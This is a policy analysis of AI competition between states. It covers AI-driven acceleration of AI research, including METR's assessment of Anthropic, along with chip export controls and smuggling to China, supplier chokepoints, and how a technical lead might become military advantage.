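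The follower is six months behind the leader in every cell of the table. "Never catch up" can mean that this lag persists, which is true in all three rows and possible even if the two become almost equal in capability. It can also mean that the leader's advantage in capability keeps growing, which is true only in the bottom row. Schmidt's remark about the slope of improvement fits the second meaning, but even in that row the follower reaches each of the leader's levels six months later.

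The lag grows if the two sides have different resources. A follower with half the leader's k takes twice as long to reach any given level, whatever the value of φ. If they start together, the follower is one year behind after two years and two years behind after four. A country that worries about falling permanently behind therefore has reason to worry about both a steep curve, which widens the capability ratio, and a shortage of chips or researchers, which widens the lag.

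### Twice as fast

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge the research loop mostly from what companies chose to publish. Then METR, which evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. They examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

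The published measurement behind this estimate is the growth of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central figure for the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

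METR is less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about the acceleration itself. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, with other factors more important in late 2025. Readers cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is consistent with the company believing it has a lead worth protecting.

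Even if METR is right about the cause, one doubling doesn't show that φ is above 1. The arrival of good programming agents could raise the pace once and leave it at the new level. Anthropic's resources were also growing, whereas the equation holds them fixed. To settle the question, we would need to know how much each further gain in capability adds to research.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI speeds up AI research enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index. They assume that efficiency grows in step with research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which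 the models gained 16 points. That is only 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, but they expect the productivity gain per point to rise as models improve.

It may have risen already. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that by November Anthropic staff informally estimated the gain at about twelvefold. Taken at face value, the increase from four to 12 would exceed the threshold if the models had gained seven points or fewer in the meantime. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The models have improved enormously since then, but people haven't necessarily become better at estimating the effect.

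Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment, reaches a figure similar to the staff's estimate by working back from the doubling. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If only the methods speed up, they have to advance two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, she raises this to about ten times, though several of the inputs are rough guesses.

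### Anthropic's statements to investors

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

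In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on November 10, it said it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It stated explicitly that it had not based this on what it had observed from current models. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that the company had also crossed the threshold on observed progress.

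The amendment is therefore a forecast by a company about to sell shares. Investors might welcome the news, but misleading them in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits, and admitting to the threshold invites regulation. The statement is good evidence of what Anthropic's management believes, but it adds no measurements to METR's.

### Better at choosing experiments

If AI is to take over research, it has to decide which experiments to run as well as write the code for them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they code. They gave 20 models eight AI research problems, such as choosing the data for training a small model. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran all the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt.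 They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the human standard (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

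The models were rapidly learning to reach a given result with fewer experiments, but their best results improved much more slowly. The quality of the best solution they found within the 40 hours had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models also tended to trust a single run, whereas the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

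Jaffe and Sherburn found no component without precedent in published research in 540 of the models' final submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments. The human experts' submissions had none either, and most of them were also new combinations of published methods. The test gave nobody much opportunity for a breakthrough, so it can't show whether models can do more than recombine known ideas.

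The more serious limitation is that each problem came with a quick and reliable score, whereas researchers at the frontier often don't know how to measure what they want. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its predictions five days after METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top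 experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, the most aggressive forecaster in the group had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues based their forecasts on existing measurements. They extended several trends, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated, and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their existing model of AI progress and kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up research by 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. The 1.7 figure is their reading of METR's estimate, which they name as the biggest single reason for the revision. Treating METR's assessment and these forecasts as separate evidence therefore counts much of the same evidence twice.

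Still, the group's previous model had badly underestimated the speed-up, although the forecasters already expected unusually fast progress. Even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

### Chips, power and harder problems

If researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress, as in Cotra's arithmetic, something else is holding it back, probably experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If half the time needed for an improvement goes to thinking and coding and the other half to waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) works out the general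 case, in which AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. TasteVal supports this, because on its problems a researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 gets as much from one chip as the human standard would from a chip 2.3 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that the loop could sustain itself under most plausible assumptions, but only in a fully automated laboratory. The loop cannot sustain itself if a third of research spending still goes to people and more than about 30% goes to experiments. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models in 2024, so laboratories then would not have met the conditions for a self-sustaining loop.

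A second problem is that some discoveries help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe research which found that improvements in AI methods have mostly helped models trained with a lot of compute. If this pattern is inherent to AI development, a laboratory with brilliant software and no new chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. But the pattern may instead have arisen because laboratories that kept getting more chips had little reason to look for methods that work with few chips.

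Electricity may limit how many chips a company can run. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. Opposition on this scale slows the feedback loop but does not stop it, since the cancelled projects are worth less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has promised to spend on compute.

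Diminishing returns have a longer record. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Some AI methods also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work grows even faster. AI can do that work, but it needs chips.

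Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding would be the best available reply to all these objections if Anthropic hadn't redacted the supporting analysis. The public evidence makes a faster pace over the next year likely, but it doesn't show that the pace would keep rising if the supply of chips stopped growing.

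The acceleration could also be limited to some fields. A computer can quickly check whether an AI training method has improved, much as it can check the answer to a mathematics problem or a programming task. Cunningham and colleagues think a runaway loop is more likely in such fields than across all fields. A leader might then have exceptional software but fairly ordinary abilities in everything that needs slow physical tests, including most weapons.

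### A window of four months

If φ is 2, as in the bottom row of the table, and a shortage of chips stops the leader at month 23, the follower continues on the same path and reaches the same level at month 29, which returns the ratio to 1. The leader is at least four times as capable as the follower only between months 22 and 26. To gain a permanent advantage, the leader must therefore change the follower's path during those four months, or during the somewhat longer period when its lead is smaller.

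The leader could try to reduce the follower's k. The most direct way is to keep chips away from the follower, by buying them first or getting a government to restrict their sale. This is slow, because the follower keeps the chips it already has. The leader could also sabotage or destroy the follower's data centres, which is an act of war if the follower is a state. Or it could use the time to build defences that the follower can't overcome even after it catches up in AI, though four months is very little time for that.

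The leader also has to stop the follower from stealing its work. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself, which would leave the United States ahead only in chips.

Another difficulty is that the leader has to recognise the window while it is open, when the usual measurements may be unreliable. The early figures give little warning, since in the table the φ = 2 leader has a smaller advantage at month 12 than the φ = 1 leader. METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. A cautious leader would also want to check that its fast-improving AI does what people intend before relying on it against a rival. Lifland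 and colleagues don't believe companies are ready to do this for a superhuman AI researcher, and want the whole industry to pause. A leader that paused alone for four months would use up its window.

### Who pays for the loop

The research loop transfers from firms to states better than any other mechanism that investors cite. A government laboratory with enough chips, engineers and electricity could run the loop without selling anything, and the same equation would describe it.

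But customers still matter because they help pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their model as an economic loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute produces better AI. AI revenue has recently grown at rates that few government budgets match outside a major war. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

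Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and compute commitments of $895 billion. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so the company is counting on enormous growth. They also roughly equal what the United States spends on its military in a year. A rich state could pay that much over several years, but it would have to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending, whereas Anthropic expects its customers to cover it.

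Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than current revenue, has paid for most of the laboratories' spending. A company that convinces investors it will stay ahead can therefore buy more chips, which makes it more likely to stay ahead. Investor expectations can also affect national power, though by a less direct route than Schmidt's. If investors lost confidence in American AI companies, the United States could lose much of the compute behind its lead unless the government paid for it.

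## When market position gives a state leverage

A government can benefit from an AI company's market position without owning the company or buying from it. If foreigners depend on the company, its home government can order it to report on them or to stop serving them. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain when this works. Their theory is probably the best argument that market dominance can become national power, because it starts from winner-take-all markets like the ones investors hope for.

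### Watching and denying

In Farrell and Newman's account, companies build international networks to save money, and network effects and economies of scale then concentrate the traffic in a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can use it as a weapon in two ways, even though nobody designed it as one. It can collect information about whoever uses the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. It can also deny a rival access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

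One of their two main cases is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973 because they feared depending on a competing system owned by a New York bank. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT, and it had become a potential chokepoint itself. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, had SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

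The United States could use the internet for surveillance because much of the world's traffic passed through American companies, which the government could compel to hand over foreigners' data. But Farrell and Newman found that the government lacked the legal institutions to make those companies cut other countries off.

### Counting by country

A state needs three things to use a chokepoint: a concentrated market, legal authority over the dominant firms, and customers who lack a good substitute. Oil usually fails the first condition because many countries sell it. SWIFT is on the European Union's territory, but the EU struggled with the second condition because it could act against a country only when all its member states agreed.

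None of these conditions requires a single winning company, because this kind of power depends on the country's market share. If three American firms split a market equally, the concentration index is 3,333, far below a monopoly's 10,000, and customers can make the firms compete on price. But a foreign customer whom the US government wants to cut off has no alternative supplier, because American law covers all three firms.

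A single dominant firm could even weaken its own government. CNAS warns that a company with a monopoly on powerful AI would be too big to fail and could resist rules it disliked. A government that can turn to a second supplier can more easily give orders to the first.

### From lithography machines to models

The table applies the three conditions to AI. The shares come from CNAS, except for lithography.

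| Layer | Main suppliers | Who has authority | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, with every extreme ultraviolet machine | Netherlands, partly the United States | Older, less precise machines |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with about two-thirds of AI chips | United States | Other American designers; Huawei |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, with most advanced AI chips | Taiwan, partly the United States | SMIC in China, at small scale |
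| Cloud services | Google, Amazon and Microsoft, with about two-thirds | United States | Smaller providers; Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | United States | Open-weight models |

Lithography is the most concentrated layer, but the United States doesn't control it alone. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, largely because of American pressure. Washington has some legal hold over the machines because ASML makes their light source in San Diego, but using this chokepoint against Dutch wishes would risk a serious quarrel with an ally.

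In chip design, Nvidia's two-thirds share would contribute about 4,400 points to the concentration index. Rivals had taken the other third by the end of 2025, but most of them, including AMD, Google and Amazon, are American, so Nvidia could lose much more of the market to them without reducing Washington's leverage. The main foreign rival is Huawei, which CNAS considers far behind the leading American designers.

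Manufacturing is a chokepoint that could hurt the United States as well. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and American AI companies would run short of chips if a blockade or an earthquake stopped production. New factories in the United States and Japan will slowly reduce this dependence. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has struggled to make advanced chips in large numbers.

The cloud figure covers all kinds of cloud computing, so the three companies' share of AI computing may differ. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei undercut the three in developing countries but are short of chips. Cloud services also offer the best opportunity for monitoring, since a provider knows who rents its computers and how much computing they use.

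The layers differ in how quickly a cut-off would hurt. A cloud company or a closed model's owner can shut a customer out within minutes. A customer who can no longer buy chips keeps the ones already installed, and they may remain useful for years. Lithography machines fall in between, because a factory can keep using them but will eventually need spare parts and servicing from ASML.

### Models that nobody can recall

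Open-weight models weaken the frontier-model chokepoint in the last row of the table, because anyone can download and run them. No government can withdraw a file that thousands of people have already copied. A foreign company that lost access to Claude could switch to an open model and, based on Epoch's average, would be about four months behind the frontier. That lag would be a nuisance for a company that summarises documents, but it could matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against attackers who still had the best models.

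The leverage that closed models provide depends on how badly customers would manage without them. Their large share of spending doesn't measure this, because it shows only that customers prefer them at current prices. CNAS also points out that the leading open models are mostly Chinese. If Washington cut a country off from American models, that country could therefore switch to Chinese ones.

A country that downloads the best Chinese model for free still needs chips to run it, and serving millions of people takes a great many advanced ones. CNAS therefore thinks controls on computing power would keep some of their value even if good models were free. These controls would be much less useful against a small group planning a cyberattack, which might need only a few computers.

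### Selling chips to China

The United States has repeatedly changed its policy on whether to use its strongest chokepoint, the supply of Nvidia chips. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just below the limits, and the government tightened the limits the following year. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the largest relaxation to December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and pay the United States 25% of the proceeds. The offer excluded the newer Blackwell chips.

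The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, wrote the detailed conditions in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for such chips with case-by-case review. Exporters have to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Laboratories in the United States must test the chips before export.

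For each product, such as the H200, the rule also caps shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. This compromise lets Nvidia sell to China while the United States keeps at least a two-to-one advantage in that product. The ratio for all computing power could be quite different, because American companies can buy newer chips that China can't, and the cap doesn't cover smuggled chips or those that Huawei makes.

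According to CNAS, the administration had not approved significant sales as of April. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the third quarter. A 25% share of that would be $600 million. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that by November 17 the company had stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast.

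By then the government was paying more attention to Chinese companies' use of American chips outside China. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that exporters need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the company receives the chips in another country. Chinese companies could still rent chips from someone else. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19 and extends the licence requirement to chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

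BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Treasury was therefore restricting China's access to chips in Malaysia while defending the sale of older ones to China.

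At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its advanced chips to verify their users' identities and locations. This requirement is a form of the panopticon effect, with a private company collecting information that a government wants. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on sustaining "America's ability to compete and lead". PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee on December 3 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

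The smuggling may be very large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records only its first destination, so the gap suggests that servers are reaching China through other countries.

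Some of those servers are ordinary and need no licence. But the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain unless many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion for 2026, several times Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells this kind of data and so has an interest in striking results. Even if the true figure were half as large, the official limits would be a poor guide to how many chips China has.

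### Two ways to win

American officials have used the goal of winning in AI to justify both selling chips and withholding them. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts that David Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. BIS gave national security as a reason both for relaxing its H200 policy in January and for tightening the rules on remote access in November.

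These policies have different goals. A sale to China is a gain if winning means having the largest share of the world market, as in *America's AI Action Plan*, but a loss if winning means having much more capable AI than China.

People who favour selling argue that customers who write their software for Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to switch to Huawei's. The sales also fund Nvidia's research, whereas a ban sends the money to Huawei, which can then improve its chips and make them more cheaply. CNAS fears that Huawei will become dominant in other countries, as it did in 5G mobile networks. The United States also can't threaten to cut off a customer that never depended on it, so a complete ban gives up the leverage it is meant to use.

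One argument for withholding chips from China is that they are in short supply, so a chip that goes there may be one that an American laboratory doesn't get. Another is that Chinese laboratories need chips for experiments as well as training, so having fewer slows their progress. China may not stay dependent on American chips anyway, because its government already wants to replace them. CNAS adds that if China is short of chips, it has to use them at home, which leaves Chinese companies with fewer to offer abroad. Withholding chips from China can therefore protect American market share in other countries.

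An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose China makes 100 units of computing power in the first year. If it can also import 100 units a year, its own production grows by 20% a year. If it can't import any, its companies have to buy Chinese chips, and production grows by 50% a year.

| Year | China's supply if the US sells | If the US withholds |
|---|---|---|
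| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 220 | 150 |
| 3 | 244 | 225 |
| 4 | 273 | 338 |
| 5 | 307 | 506 |

Withholding leaves China with a smaller annual supply for the first three years and a larger one from the fourth. By the end of the fifth year, China has received more in total than it would have with imports. If a ban raised the growth of Chinese production to only 30%, China's annual supply wouldn't exceed what it would have been with imports until the sixth year. If growth stayed at 20%, China would have 100 fewer units every year than with imports.

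Controls on lithography matter so much to the case for withholding chips because they limit how fast Chinese manufacturers can grow. Even with plenty of customers, manufacturers without advanced lithography machines can't expand fast enough to meet demand. Withholding chips can work for a long time if China can't get these machines, but if it learns to make them, the ban will have given its manufacturers a protected market.

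The choice also depends on when the advantage matters most. Someone who expects AI to surpass human researchers in 2027 will care about the first two rows of the table and favour withholding, while someone who expects decades of competition will care more about the later rows. The forecasts in the previous section strengthen the case for withholding only for people who believe them.

CNAS would have the United States sell chips to most countries and strictly limit sales to China. This policy is consistent on paper but hard to maintain in practice. A Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips adds to American market share, but if it rents them to a Chinese laboratory, China gets to use the chips that the limits were meant to withhold. The November 19 rule targets such cases. Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, which Nanos and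 colleagues consider a larger gap.

### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which was overtaking OpenAI in revenue, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They didn't return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had said it imposed no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

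Seven years earlier, Farrell and Newman had found that the US government couldn't use American internet companies as chokepoints. Export control law now appears to give it that power over AI models, at least closed ones. If Anthropic had released the weights of its two models, customers could have kept using their copies whatever the Commerce Department ordered.

The withdrawal is evidence against treating a company's commercial lead as its country's lead. For 19 days the government gave up American sales to control American technology. Competition made this easier, because customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, an order to withdraw its best models would have disrupted far more businesses, and the government might have hesitated to give it. The episode supports CNAS's warning about a company that is too big to fail.

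Foreign customers also learned that Washington can take an American model off the market. A hospital in Brazil or a bank in Germany now has a stronger reason to keep an open model as a backup. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the withdrawal, so it shows no sign of a mass departure. But customers can prepare a substitute long before they stop paying for the original, so Washington could lose leverage well before Anthropic's revenue falls.

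### Where business and security part

Companies and governments disagree most visibly over chips. Chip companies want to sell wherever there is demand, and China is a huge market. They have no commercial reason to care whether a customer's government is a rival unless a law gives them one. According to CNAS, the US government wants to keep most advanced computing power at home and in allied countries.

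Demand for secure AI models depends on who is buying. CNAS expects large businesses and governments to want reliable, secure systems because a failure would do them serious harm. Ordinary consumers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. Safeguards against misuse take up 5% to 16% of the computing power used to run leading models, according to reports that CNAS cites, so a company that skips them can charge less.

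A third kind of customer is the AI company itself. A company that keeps its best model for its own research, or uses it to pick stocks, has no buyers to reassure, so governments may know little about what the model can do. This limits the panopticon effect even at home. CNAS proposes requiring companies to disclose certain severe risks to the government, including risks from models they never sell.

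CNAS notes that military and police customers may press companies to remove safeguards, and cites a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example. It also warns that if rivals can copy new models cheaply, companies will stop paying to develop them. A country could then lose its technical lead because its market was too competitive, even though that competition helps its government control the companies.

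CNAS considers a market with a few strong companies the most likely outcome. It thinks a government could influence such a market more easily than a monopoly or hundreds of small firms. That is plausible for the United States, where the leading companies are based. A country with none of them would face a few foreign suppliers that all answered to the same foreign government.

### Two AI powers

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, doubts that either the United States or China can dominate AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the two countries are taking different paths to AI leadership, and rejects the idea of a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". He forecasts two AI powers with different strengths.

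The supplier shares fit this forecast. American companies dominate chip design, cloud services and closed models, while China is strong in open models and, according to CNAS, arguably more competitive in applications. China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, metals used in the magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced broad new licence requirements for exporting them, then suspended the requirements after the summit that preceded Trump's H200 decision. Each country can therefore hurt the other by withholding exports, which gives both a reason for restraint.

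Kahl's argument is weaker if AI becomes able to improve itself. The United States and China could split the world market for years and still become very unequal in capability if one of them automated its AI research first. His essay came out ten months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The market evidence supports a world with two AI powers, but it doesn't show whether that world would last if one country's AI suddenly became much more capable.

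### What a cut-off can't do

Leverage tends to shrink when a state uses it. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American suppliers. Farrell and Newman report that this apparently prompted the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. The United States soon lifted the ban, but China continued to invest in its own chips.

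Farrell and Newman think allies could damage American leverage more than rivals could. Allies rely more on the networks the United States controls, and some of them have the money and expertise to build alternatives. This applies to AI too, since the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply machines, chips and materials that the United States can't easily replace. An ally that came to see American models as unreliable might also hesitate to enforce American limits on chips.

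A cut-off can still achieve a lot before substitutes arrive. In 2015, three years after its banks lost access to SWIFT, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The sanctions were only one of the reasons, and the demand was limited enough for Iran's government to accept it and stay in power. A government that believed a cut-off was meant to leave it permanently defenceless would have much less reason to give in.

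Russia responded very differently in 2022. After it invaded Ukraine, Western governments cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT and banned exports of advanced chips to Russia. Russia bought chips through intermediaries at higher prices, switched much of its trade to the yuan, and was still fighting three years later. These restrictions made the war more expensive for Russia but did not affect the nuclear weapons it already had.

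## From a technical lead to a military outcome

A state that withstands sanctions can still lose a war, so a lead in AI might achieve in battle what it can't through trade. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn sets out the steps this would take. A state first has to develop better AI and deploy it. The AI then has to provide a specific competitive advantage, such as spotting enemy ships sooner. Finally, the state needs a theory of victory, which explains how that advantage will get it what it wants despite enemy opposition. Lohn thinks policymakers concentrate on winning the race for AI and neglect the last two steps.

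### Types of advantage and theories of victory

Lohn sorts competitive advantages into eight types, including better information, the first move, more materiel (weapons and supplies) and more options to choose from. Each type can be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive, depending on the contest. A poker player who could see everyone's cards would win nearly every night, but a chess player gains nothing from seeing the board, because the opponent sees it too. Information can do harm if a commander trusts a sensor that the enemy has learned to fool. Lohn expects AI to provide some decisive advantages, but he thinks bottlenecks outside AI and enemy countermeasures will limit their number. He also thinks the lead in AI may be too small and brief to produce many.

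Even a decisive advantage in one contest may not win a war. Lohn's six theories of victory include cooperation, in which both sides seek to benefit; dominance, in which a stronger side enforces its will on a weaker one; and denial, in which one side stops a rival from achieving its goals. He regards dominance as the main American approach to AI, in both government and business, and export controls as an example of denial. Success differs under each theory. For example, chip controls that slow China's laboratories work as denial even if they never give the United States power over China.

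Researchers at RAND have proposed five theories of victory for an American war with China. NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory* lists them as dominance, denial, devaluing, cost-imposition and brinkmanship. Devaluing means convincing the enemy that its prize is worth less than it thought, cost-imposition means making the war too damaging to continue, and brinkmanship means threatening to escalate until the enemy backs down. Only dominance works without persuading the enemy to stop, because it leaves the enemy physically unable to fight. A decisive strategic advantage requires the power to dominate every rival in this way.

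### Years to deploy

A technical lead can fail to become a military advantage as early as deployment. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls America's slim lead in models "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, treat developing AI and integrating it into national security organisations as two separate races. If the leader needs four years to deploy a new capability, and a follower that starts four months later needs only three years, the follower will deploy it eight months before the leader.

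In a 2018 article, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that new technology helps the armed forces that reorganise around it, which may not be those of the country that invented it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers at the end of the First World War, but for years the Royal Navy used them mainly to support its battleships. Japan and the United States learned to use carriers as their main striking force, and by 1942 both were ahead of Britain. Persuading officers who had spent their careers on battleships to accept a smaller role was harder than copying a ship.

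Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, which is built for one limited task, such as playing the board game Go. A more general system could do some of the adapting itself, for example by planning training or the supply of spare parts. This could shorten the years of adaptation described in the Cipher Brief, although senior officers would still have to agree to the changes.

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) examined how AI could affect four competitions fundamental to war. In the competition between quantity and quality, AI pilots could make large numbers of cheap drones useful without large numbers of trained crews. In the one between hiding and finding, AI can search sensor data for a target, but it can also control decoys and generate false signals. In the one between centralised and decentralised command, AI could let headquarters direct a whole battle, or let scattered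 units keep fighting after they lose contact. In the one between cyber offence and defence, AI can help one side break into computer networks and the other side repair them.

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the US military to look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mission command means that commanders set a goal and let their subordinates decide how to reach it. Following this advice would be a considerable change for armed forces that have long relied on small numbers of excellent, very expensive aircraft and ships. The approach would also suit China, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so the country with the best AI models may not gain the most from AI.

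The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded, wants the United States to regain military-technological superiority, but SCSP's requirements for this are mostly organisational. *Offset X Evolved* (2025) calls for a software advantage, but also for dispersed forces, better teamwork between people and machines, and the ability to keep sensing, communicating and supplying troops under attack.

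### Rock, paper, scissors, dynamite

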